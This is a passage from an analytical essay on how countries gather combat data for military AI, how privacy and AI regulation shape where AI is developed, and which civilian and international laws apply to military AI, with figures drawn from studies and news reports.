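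CSET's rule therefore holds best for recognising things that appear mostly in war. The exceptions give a data-rich country little advantage, because the civilian data that transfers to military uses is mostly public text, code and photographs, which its rivals also have.

### How Ukraine made its footage tradeable

Ukraine was early to prepare combat data for experiments on a large scale. Its forces' battle-management system, DELTA, receives video from drones. The team behind DELTA also built Avengers Labs, a platform where companies train models on this footage. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform's dataset contains 5 million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets. The aerial targets include the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches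 in large numbers.

Some press reports give the figure as more than 5 million videos, not frames. One is Слово и дело's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), which relays a New York Times article. The difference is large, because 5 million consecutive frames at 30 a second would make less than two days of film. The ministry runs the platform, so its count of frames is probably right. The set's value lies more in its labels and variety than in its size, with frames from day and night and from tens of thousands of combat flights.

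A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, is meant to help interceptor drones find and hit Shahed drones by themselves. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, created it with the American data-analysis company Palantir. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that only Ukrainian firms could use it in January 2026 because the data was so sensitive. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that month that Russia could make more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000.

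| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Detecting and intercepting enemy drones | Recognising targets on the ground and in the air |
| Data | Visual and thermal images of aerial targets | 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA |
| Ukrainian users | More than 100 companies | More than 30 companies |
| Foreign users | None at its launch | Up to 12 British companies, and a Danish defence AI centre |

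On 12 March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukraine would also let allies train drone software on its data, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. That month the cabinet adopted conditions for companies that want to join Avengers Labs. The conditions exclude firms whose owners or managers have ties to Russia, firms that own businesses there, and firms under sanctions.

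In April, Germany agreed a partnership that covers data from DELTA (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). On 24 August, President Volodymyr Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed the agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents* reported Denmark's agreement in November.

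In return, Britain offers the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies. DroneXL (2026) argues that the exchange also includes Britain's decision to let the missile-maker MBDA release classified information about British parts of the SCALP missile, which Ukraine wants to assemble itself. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, which announces the partnership, also mentions the missile, but not as part of the exchange. The partnership's modest first project combines Ukrainian data with technology from the Bristol start-up Sintela to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect British bases from intruders. Janes (2026) quotes a defence source who said Britain was also considering using the data for decision support and target identification.

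These deals depend on the data staying inside the platform. The British defence ministry selects the companies by competition, and Ukraine then puts them through export-control checks. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the companies work inside a secure perimeter and can't download the dataset. Ukraine anonymises the frames and releases them after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

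A company picks a category of frames, such as trucks at night, and trains its own model on them in an isolated computing environment. It can then take the model out and install it on a drone or a ground robot. Access is free, but the company must license the software to Ukraine's armed forces. Because the frames stay in the isolated environment, Ukraine can offer them to one partner after another without losing control of them, though some of their value leaves with each model. China's data planners want something similar for civilian records.

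### How well the Ukrainian systems work

Most of the performance figures come from interested parties. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that a system trained on the Avengers dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. Three products built with the Avengers Labs platform are already in use on the battlefield, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). The ministry also says, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, that a Brave1 company has automated 95 percent of the drone interception process.

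A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since a system that flagged everything would find every target. The head of one company that trained a model on the platform put its false alarms at under 5 percent, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. That could mean that under 5 percent of alerts were wrong, which would be very good, or that the model wrongly flagged under 5 percent of the frames with no target, which would be much less good. In the second case, if 10 frames in 1,000 contained a target, a detector with the ministry's 70 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate would find 7 targets and raise about 50 false alarms. The company's figure also comes from training, where the images resemble the ones the model has learned from.

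Domain shift applies to this data too. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The New York Times that Ukrainian data might work less well in conflicts with other weapons and equipment. This matters less for Britain and Denmark, whose forces are most likely to face Russian tanks and drones. The Shahed footage is also useful in the Middle East, where Iran has launched barrages of the same drone. In March 2026, Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four countries there that had asked for help.

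### Other holders of combat data

The United States has decades of operational records, but its analysts struggle to get at them. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes an analyst who takes a month to answer a question and spends 28 days of it finding the data, begging for access and cleaning it. According to the article, a typical analyst spends up to 80 percent of the working week on such tasks. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, compared data to mineral ore rather than oil. In 2020 General John Hyten, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, expected the Pentagon to need another ten years to manage its data effectively, according to CNAS (2020).

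These accounts are several years old, but the difficulty remains. In GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, calls adoption the toughest challenge. His staff have to work out how to use AI in the right secure environment while giving it the material it needs. A model that can read only one classification level or one unit's files misses information held at other levels or by other units. Goldman and Grossman add that in armed forces one organisation typically runs the computers, another builds the models and a third uses them, with little contact between them.

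American forces have overcome this under pressure. In 2007, when roadside bombs were killing soldiers in Iraq, the National Security Agency set up a system there that combined intercepted communications with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground. Processing the data in Iraq cut the wait for information from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

Russia has fought as long as Ukraine and also collects combat data for AI. According to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, it is not known how Russia handles the data or whether it shares any with Iran, China or North Korea. Israel holds a different kind of data, which its intelligence services have gathered through decades of surveillance of Palestinians. In 2024, journalists reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants from surveillance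 records on most of Gaza's residents. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described its software as a tool for analysts.

China is the important case for the claim about data-rich countries, and its specialists are worried about the military's data. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, 59 of which discussed obstacles. Staff of the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some of the military's data is on paper and seldom reaches a computer. Others complained that the People's Liberation Army keeps poor track of the data it owns and that its services have difficulty sharing it.

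The more serious shortage is of combat data. The army has to rely partly on exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a system trained on them may behave differently in battle. Simulations take time and money. Some of the specialists doubt that anyone can label combat data reliably, given the confusion of battle and the enemy's attempts to deceive. Ukraine's 5 million frames suggest that reliable labels are possible for pictures of vehicles, which an annotator can usually identify, but the doubts may well be justified for labels of what an enemy unit was trying to do. The specialists also criticize the army's testing and evaluation, so weaknesses caused by poor data might go unnoticed until a war.

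Bresnick cautions that these articles are limited evidence, because many of the writers don't work for the army and may not know about its secret programmes, while those who do may have to keep quiet. He counted some recommendations for future work as signs of a present weakness, because open criticism of the army can damage a career. Censorship would tend to hide problems, so the published complaints deserve some weight, although writers who want research funding have a reason to stress what is missing. The articles stop at the end of 2022, but Chinese companies' progress with language models since then has not given the army any combat footage.

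### Simulated battles and generated pictures

A country without combat data can try to create synthetic data. In the older method, engineers place a three-dimensional model of a vehicle in a virtual scene and render it from many distances and angles. Because the vehicle's exact position is already in the software, each image can be labelled perfectly with almost no extra work. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding many simulated images to a few real ones improved the detection of military vehicles, and making the simulated images more varied improved it further.

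The team at TNO also tried a newer method. They started from FLUX, a commercial model that produces images from written descriptions. It could already draw a generic armoured vehicle but couldn't distinguish between specific types. The researchers adapted it separately for each of their 15 vehicles, using the same 8 or 24 real pictures they used for the detector, and generated 150 new images of each. Another model then drew the boxes.

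The measure, mAP50, combines how many vehicles a detector finds with how often it is wrong, and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. With eight real pictures per vehicle, the generated images raised the score by up to 8.0 percent, and the gain was smaller with more real pictures. Using outlines from the three-dimensional models to control each vehicle's pose added another 4.1 percent with eight real pictures, but gave no further gain with 24.

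Generated data helps most where real data is scarcest. It doesn't remove the need for real data, because a model trained on artificial images faces another domain shift when it is used on real ones. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) describes the usual remedies, which are to mix real images into the training set or to fine-tune on them afterwards.

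Photographs of the Abrams and Leopard tanks are on the web, so China's engineers can train a passable recogniser without fighting a war. Simulating an enemy who changes camouflage and jamming every few weeks is much harder, because the simulation's designers have to know what such a war looks like. A country that has only watched one from a distance is likely to leave the same things out of its simulations as it leaves out of its exercises.

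### Whose population the records describe

Data on a whole population is most useful to an army when it covers the people the army is looking for. Israel's records on Gaza are an example. They came from surveillance of another population, not from having a large population of its own. China's police footage and payment records describe its own citizens. They could help it control unrest at home, or recognise faces and voices in a territory where many people speak Chinese, but they would be of little use for finding an American destroyer or a missile launcher hidden in the hills of Taiwan.

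The indirect benefit is probably larger. A huge home market supports companies that employ engineers, build drones and know how to handle large datasets. Some of the writers Bresnick studied want the army to use these companies to process its data more cheaply and improve its quality. This could speed up the cleaning and labelling that CSET considers decisive, provided the army lets outsiders see its records.

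## How regulation affects where AI is built

China's large home market keeps its companies in the country, but a start-up in Berlin or a firm planning a new data centre has more choice about where to locate, and regulation is one factor in that choice. Regulation can burden an AI developer in four ways.

The most visible effect of regulation is the cost of complying with it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, companies have to keep records of how they use personal data, assess risky projects in advance and delete people's data on request. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites survey estimates of $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for large ones.

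Regulatory delay costs developers money even when the paperwork is cheap, because a product or data centre earns nothing until it is approved. Privacy and copyright law can also prevent developers from using training data or make them pay for it, which makes their models worse or more expensive.

Companies can face heavy fines and damages after the event even in a country with few advance rules. Jernite and colleagues note that the United States relies on lawsuits to deal with harm afterwards. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

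### When lighter rules change the choice

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to build at home or abroad. Let B be what a site is worth to the firm before any rules, given the engineers, chips, energy, capital and customers within reach. Let R be the regulatory burden at that site in the same currency, and K the cost of moving. The firm goes abroad only if

R_home − R_abroad > (B_home − B_abroad) + K

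The saving on rules has to exceed everything the firm gives up by leaving.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) give realistic values for some of these terms in *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries over twelve years. In the United States it would be worth about $10 billion over its life. A three-month delay would cost it $178 million, and a year's delay about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks $338 million. They built the model mostly on public data and trust its trends more than its exact figures.

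Now suppose that the site at home is worth $10 billion and a site in a more permissive country is worth $9.7 billion, because engineers are scarcer there. To favour the move, assume that moving costs nothing and that the other country imposes no regulatory burden.

| Rule at home | Burden | Value at home after rules | Value abroad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance programme at the top of the GDPR survey range | $70 million | $9.93 billion | $9.7 billion | Stay |
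| Three-month wait for approval | $178 million | $9.82 billion | $9.7 billion | Stay |
| One-year wait for approval | $550 million | $9.45 billion | $9.7 billion | Move |

The firm is indifferent between the two sites when the delay is about six months. If the foreign site were worth only $9.4 billion, even a one-year delay would not persuade the firm to build there.

Delay matters most in this model, but AI law causes little of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 22 months from project approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Germany's electricity grid is among the most congested in Europe, and South Korea's grid upgrades are often late. Germany ranks last of the ten countries and Finland ranks in the top four, although the GDPR and the EU AI Act apply in both.

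A company can also put its engineers in one place and its chips in another. California passed 62 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than twice as many as any other state, according to Stanford HAI. It also received $218 billion of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025, The Next Web (2026) reported. Companies build data centres fastest in places like Texas, where building permission is easier to get.

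Differences in regulation may not affect where the leading American laboratories build AI, because moving abroad may be too difficult for them. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company would have to move large numbers of chips that the American government can track, and that banks, shippers and cloud providers would face legal trouble if they helped it leave illegally.

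### Rules on building and rules on selling

The R in the formula covers only rules on working in a place, not rules on selling there. Let V be what a firm earns from customers in a market, and S the cost of meeting that market's rules on selling. A firm that sells chatbots to Europeans nets V − S from them whether its engineers work in Berlin or Texas, so S does not affect its choice between the two sites.

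The GDPR covers any company in the EU and any company elsewhere that offers goods or services to people there. The AI Act likewise applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market. A Berlin start-up that moves to Texas and keeps its European customers therefore keeps most of its European obligations, although the GDPR no longer governs how it handles its American customers' data. It would have to give up its European customers to avoid those obligations entirely.

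Some companies hold products back because of regulation. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule, companies comply with it or evade it, the government decides whether to pursue the evaders, and companies may then leave the market. Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship. In Europe, companies have more often delayed a product than abandoned the market.

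*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7 percent. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, mostly data protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the European Commission could not yet enforce them.

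The delays have become rarer, perhaps because regulators have clarified what the GDPR requires. GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It also reports that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model from public release, so American security rules may now threaten Europeans' access to models more than the GDPR does. These findings concern where people can use a model, and the four companies did not have to move a laboratory to delay a release.

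### What the GDPR changed

The GDPR took effect in May 2018. Demirer and colleagues studied its effects using seven years of records from a global cloud provider, which show how much data each customer stored and how much computing it did each month. They compared firms operating only in the EU with similar firms in the same industries operating only in the United States, before and after the law. Two years after it took effect, the EU firms were storing 26 percent less data than the American firms and doing 15 percent less computing.

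To turn this into a cost, the economists estimated how easily firms can replace data with computing. If data becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to computing, a typical firm cuts its use of data relative to computing by only 3 to 4 percent. The fall in storage therefore implies that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 22 percent, and by 28 percent for software firms. Production costs rose much less, by 0.6 percent in software, 0.2 percent in services and 0.1 percent in manufacturing, because data makes up less than a quarter of what firms spend on data and computing, which together are a small part of their total costs. The increase came to €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied.

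A 0.6 percent rise in variable production costs is too small to make many software firms move abroad. However, the estimate covers only those costs and leaves out multinationals, products that firms never developed and the benefits of privacy. Larger firms and those that relied more on computing faced smaller increases, which suggests that the law burdens a big AI laboratory less than a small company with a customer database.

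The effect on investment looks larger. Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, used two databases of venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, EU start-ups closed 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The decline was about 31 percent for start-ups that depended more on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals. The decline was largest in the first six months, and the study covers less than a year after the law took effect, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

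A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that foreign investors had pulled back too. It compared industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that don't, in Europe and the United States. In the data-heavy European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent relative to the others. American investors also led fewer rounds there, a role that usually involves checking the company and organising the deal.

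NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that European investors made fewer deals in both Europe and the United States after the GDPR. If they had simply been escaping the law, their American deals should have risen, so the drop in Europe doesn't show that the money moved somewhere more permissive.

Small firms bore most of the burden. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2.1 percent fall in technology firms' profits and describes the shift in favour of large firms as the most reliable finding in this research. A country that discourages start-ups may lose the company that would have become its leading AI laboratory, and none of these studies could detect companies that were never founded.

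### Europe's lag and the American lead

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the view that regulation holds Europe back. It counts European patent applications before and after three sets of EU rules, including the GDPR and the AI Act. After the GDPR, EU applications for privacy technology grew by 23 percent and American ones by 47 percent. But among patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, which it treats as higher quality, EU applications grew by 71 percent and American ones by 44 percent. This filter may reflect cooperation between neighbouring countries as much as quality. The test of the AI Act is much weaker because it compares 2016–2020 with 2021 alone, when the Act was only a proposal.

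They also tried to explain why the EU spends a smaller share of its income on research than the United States does. Divided capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each accounted for a third to a half of the gap (the shares overlap). Regulation accounted for about 2 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, they measured regulation with a general OECD index of product market rules, which captures little of what the GDPR or the AI Act requires.

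Tomić and Dragičević found no sign that American companies depended on European inventors. Each year from 2018 to 2022, more AI patents had an American inventor and an EU applicant than had an EU inventor and an American applicant. But the records list inventors by where they live, so a French researcher who has moved to San Francisco counts as American. The finding therefore can't rule out the brain drain that European politicians fear.

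The locations of AI firms also suggest that capital and scale matter. *The geography of AI firms*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements by Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), identifies 1,246 companies that produce AI or its inputs and are worth more than $500 million. Nearly 700 are in the United States, about 250 in China, 59 in the euro area, 42 in Israel and 40 in Britain. Countries with larger economies, more research spending and more venture capital have more of them. These are correlations, and regulation can itself affect venture capital. If the GDPR deterred investors, some of Europe's apparent shortage of capital is an effect of the law.

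Leading models are even more concentrated in a few countries. American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30, up from 15 the year before, according to The Next Web's report on Stanford's latest AI Index. Notable models include those that are state of the art or widely cited, for example. Stanford HAI's wider count, which includes minor models, reached 1,618 for the United States by 2025, 849 for China, 229 for Britain, 141 for France and 74 for the whole of the Middle East and North Africa.

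The number of AI laws does little to explain this ranking. The United States passed 25 national AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, the most in the G20, while Russia and Saudi Arabia passed few or none. Counting laws is a crude measure of regulation, since one strict law can restrict developers more than twenty lenient ones, but a lack of AI law isn't enough to attract a laboratory.

### Governments that bid for AI work

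Some governments are trying to attract AI work, and lenient copyright law can influence where that work is done more than leniency in other areas of law. Copyright law mostly depends on where the copying takes place, so a developer can choose to train its models in a country with lenient rules.

Since January 2019, Japan has allowed anyone to copy works for purposes such as data analysis, where the aim is not to enjoy the work, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for computational data analysis, even for profit, if the developer has lawful access to the work, and a contract can't take this right away. The EU also allows commercial text and data mining but lets copyright owners opt out. American law has no specific exception, so developers have to argue in court that training is fair use.

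In the location model, these exceptions lower R for training but have little effect on S. The AI Act still requires a developer that trains in Singapore and sells in Europe to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the chatbot reproduces a novel for a reader in Paris, French law may apply to that copy.

Stanford HAI's count of AI models from East Asia and the Pacific, excluding China, rose from 39 in 2018 to 330 in 2025. The count grew slightly faster than that of the United States, but from a much smaller base, and it includes South Korea, which has no copyright exception like those in Japan and Singapore. Those exceptions may have helped a little, but the leading laboratories haven't moved their main work to Tokyo or Singapore. In 2025 Japan also passed a law to promote AI, which creates a national plan and a strategy headquarters under the prime minister.

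The United States has tried to attract AI development through deregulation. In January 2025 President Trump revoked earlier federal directives on AI, and in July the White House issued an action plan with orders on data centres, exports and government purchasing. A December order aimed to limit state AI laws. The Senate had already rejected a ten-year ban on such laws, and the states passed 150 of them in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 in 2020. Developers in the United States therefore face lighter federal regulation but a growing number of state laws.

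Deregulation has not brought more researchers to the United States. The number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

The Gulf states offer energy, capital and speed. The UAE came first in the Carnegie model, just ahead of the United States, and OpenAI chose it for one of its large Stargate data centres. But the model's main ranking does not account for the war between the United States and Iran, which disrupted Emirati ports. Iran's military has also publicly threatened the Stargate site. In a short-war scenario, with a six-month delay and higher building and insurance costs, returns in the UAE fall to 1.7 percent below American ones. In a longer war, the UAE drops to sixth, 7.8 percent behind, a risk that light regulation can't make up for.

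### What the EU AI Act now requires

Europe has moved toward stricter regulation, though more slowly than it planned. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts civilian uses of AI by risk and exempts systems used only for military purposes. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Examples of high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan.

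The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document them, have them assessed before sale, run a quality management system and monitor the systems afterwards. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules, which are stricter for the largest models. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable.

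| Obligation | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025 (fines possible since 2 August 2026) |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
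| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt from most of them unless its maker significantly changes its design. Companies therefore have a reason to release early. The Omnibus also extended simpler paperwork and lower fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees, subject to limits on turnover or assets, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But it also gave the EU's AI Office new powers to carry out inspections and impose daily penalties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

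The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus's changes are more cosmetic than real, because Brussels has only delayed the excessive demands on high-risk systems. If that is right, the Omnibus is weak evidence of a race to the bottom. The delay may also be a burden. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* argues that firms suffer more from not knowing what a law will demand than from the demands themselves. A company that had prepared for August 2026 has now learned that a deadline can change in the week before it.

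### Whether strict allies help China

ITIF complains that allies' rules help Chinese companies, and it supports this with figures on the burden on American ones. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 hours, a year's work for 355 engineers, complying with the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. American companies have paid 83 percent of all GDPR fines while supplying 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services. In 2024 the EU took $6.7 billion from American technology companies.

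The figures show that American companies pay the most, but the cost is too small to hold back their AI work much. The 355 employees were about half of one percent of Meta's workforce of roughly 70,000. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing at about $670 billion in 2026, a hundred times the sum the EU took in 2024. The Digital Markets Act also isn't an AI law, and much of the fined conduct concerned social media and advertising.

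ITIF is also wrong that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home. China's privacy law has been in force since November 2021, and in March 2025 regulators finished rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content. These add to the security assessments that held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Chinese developers who want European customers also have to obey European law, which applies equally to everyone who sells there.

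On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. Price and openness explain this growth better than EU law does, because most of OpenRouter's customers are not choosing models under European rules.

One version of ITIF's worry is justified. Fines threaten a company with offices and revenue in Europe much more than a Chinese laboratory that has no assets there and publishes its weights for free. A European start-up can download those weights in an afternoon. This is an example of the partial evasion in the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, where firms that comply are at a disadvantage to those that don't. Stronger enforcement would address this problem better than weaker rules.

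Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes. Countries could keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage, agree on common rules, follow a single strict regulator whose standard companies adopt everywhere, or split into separate markets with separate products. They expect a partial split, in which governments insist on their own rules for strategic matters such as compute and training data and cooperate on the rest. The costs that ITIF describes come mostly from such a split, since companies pay to comply with several sets of rules without moving. Lancieri and colleagues weigh those costs against a risk that ITIF doesn't discuss, that companies will threaten to leave to get the rules they want.

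China shows that a country can regulate the sale of AI heavily and still develop strong AI. Its regulators can delay a chatbot's release without stopping the company from training the next model. The domestic market is large enough to make compliance worthwhile, and most leading foreign chatbots are absent from it. China's rules are also uniform, since a local regulation that contradicts national law has no force, whereas an American company has to keep track of fifty states' laws. By March 2026, the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI. China might have done even better with lighter rules, but nobody can test that.

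American export controls on advanced chips limit Chinese developers more than any other rule. Chinese companies are engaging in regulatory arbitrage by renting those chips in data centres in other Asian countries and training their models there.

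## The rules that apply to military AI

The laws that delay a chatbot's release in France or China hardly affect those countries' armies, because legislators exempted defence. Armed forces answer to the international law of war and to their own ministries' policies. Since 2026, American courts have also been deciding how far an AI company can limit what an army does with its product.

### Where civilian law stops

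Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. For example, the Act's ban on scraping the internet for faces doesn't stop a contractor from building a facial recognition database solely for an army, although national law may.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company trains a network to spot vehicles in drone footage and sells it only to armies, the Act doesn't apply. Once the company also sells it to the border police, it has to meet any requirements the Act sets for that use. According to the Act's preamble, a military system also comes under the Act if the army lends it to the police or for disaster relief. The exemption exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had little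 authority to regulate their weapons.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU. Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty. It also lets governments exempt national security work, but only if they respect international human rights law. The exclusion for defence has no such condition.

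China's 2023 measures on generative AI need no military exemption because they apply only to products offered to the public. They don't cover a bank's internal chatbot, or an arms manufacturer that doesn't offer its product to the public. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces under Xi Jinping, also makes laws for them, and the Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the rules on military data to the Commission.

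### How civilian rules still reach defence

*Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025) warns that civilian rules affect armed forces despite these exemptions, and identifies three ways this happens.

Armies often buy or adapt commercial models, so civilian rules on general-purpose models can change the tools available to them even when military use is exempt. A few companies dominate the field, so a change in competition law could also change who can supply an army. The delayed EU releases that GovAI counted show how civilian law can keep a model from customers.

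Judges can also decide that a civilian law applies to some military activities. The law of war governs AI in military operations, but Cheverton expects questions of criminal, contractual and other liability to arise outside them. If software that schedules aircraft maintenance misses a fault and a mechanic is hurt on a domestic base, a court may have to decide whether the developer is liable.

Civilian rules can make military systems more expensive or riskier to build. Privacy and copyright law limit the data that contractors can train on. Restrictions on police surveillance shrink the market for tools that intelligence agencies also want, which raises the price of each copy. Limits on moving data across borders make it harder for allies to develop a system together. A public register of AI models could help an enemy work out which model a military tool runs on.

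Cheverton does not estimate the size of any of these effects. The paper's sponsor, PrimerAI, sells AI to armed forces. The GDPR's small effect on production costs suggests the added expense would be minor in most defence budgets. Civilian rules can also save armies money. Cheverton advises them to adopt civilian technical standards and safety tools instead of inventing their own, especially where military and civil aircraft share airspace.

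### The law that binds every state

International humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that limit how armies fight, applies to AI as it does to artillery. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

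Whether an autonomous weapon is lawful therefore depends largely on where and when someone uses it. A commander who sends a tank-hunting drone over empty desert can be fairly sure that it will hit only tanks. Using the same drone over farmland full of tractors might be unlawful.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon or method of warfare would, in some or all circumstances, violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds them. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon or method. More than 170 states are parties, including China, Russia, Ukraine, Britain, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and every member of the EU. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The International Committee of the Red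 Cross argues that even states outside the Protocol must review new weapons, because they can't otherwise be sure of obeying the international law that does bind them. American policy has required legal reviews since the 1970s.

Article 36 is a weak check in practice. It sets no procedure or deadline for reviews, gives no outside body the power to inspect them, and doesn't require states to publish the results. Only a minority of the parties have disclosed that they have a regular review procedure.

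AI also makes the review harder, because a lawyer can't judge whether a weapon distinguishes tanks from tractors without knowing how often it confuses them. Suppose the army wants 95 percent confidence that a system misidentifies fewer than 1 in 100 targets. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 100 would have just under a 5 percent chance of identifying 299 targets in a row correctly, so the testers need about 300 trials without a mistake. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000. The results only cover the conditions in which the army ran the trials, and a software update or a new landscape could invalidate them.

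Lawyers in the United States now have less time to review weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on these weapons on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Any testing would come before the 10 days begin, but a reviewer who doubts the results has little time to question them. The Pentagon's release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces, says the memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the memo in November. Most of these weapons are aimed at machines,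 so a mistake with one is less likely to kill civilians than a mistake with a weapon that targets vehicles or people.

### What the American directive requires

The United States has published more about its own rules than most military powers. The main text is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and last publicly revised in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2024), it restricts autonomous weapons but doesn't prohibit them, and the United States already has some that are computer-controlled air and missile defences.

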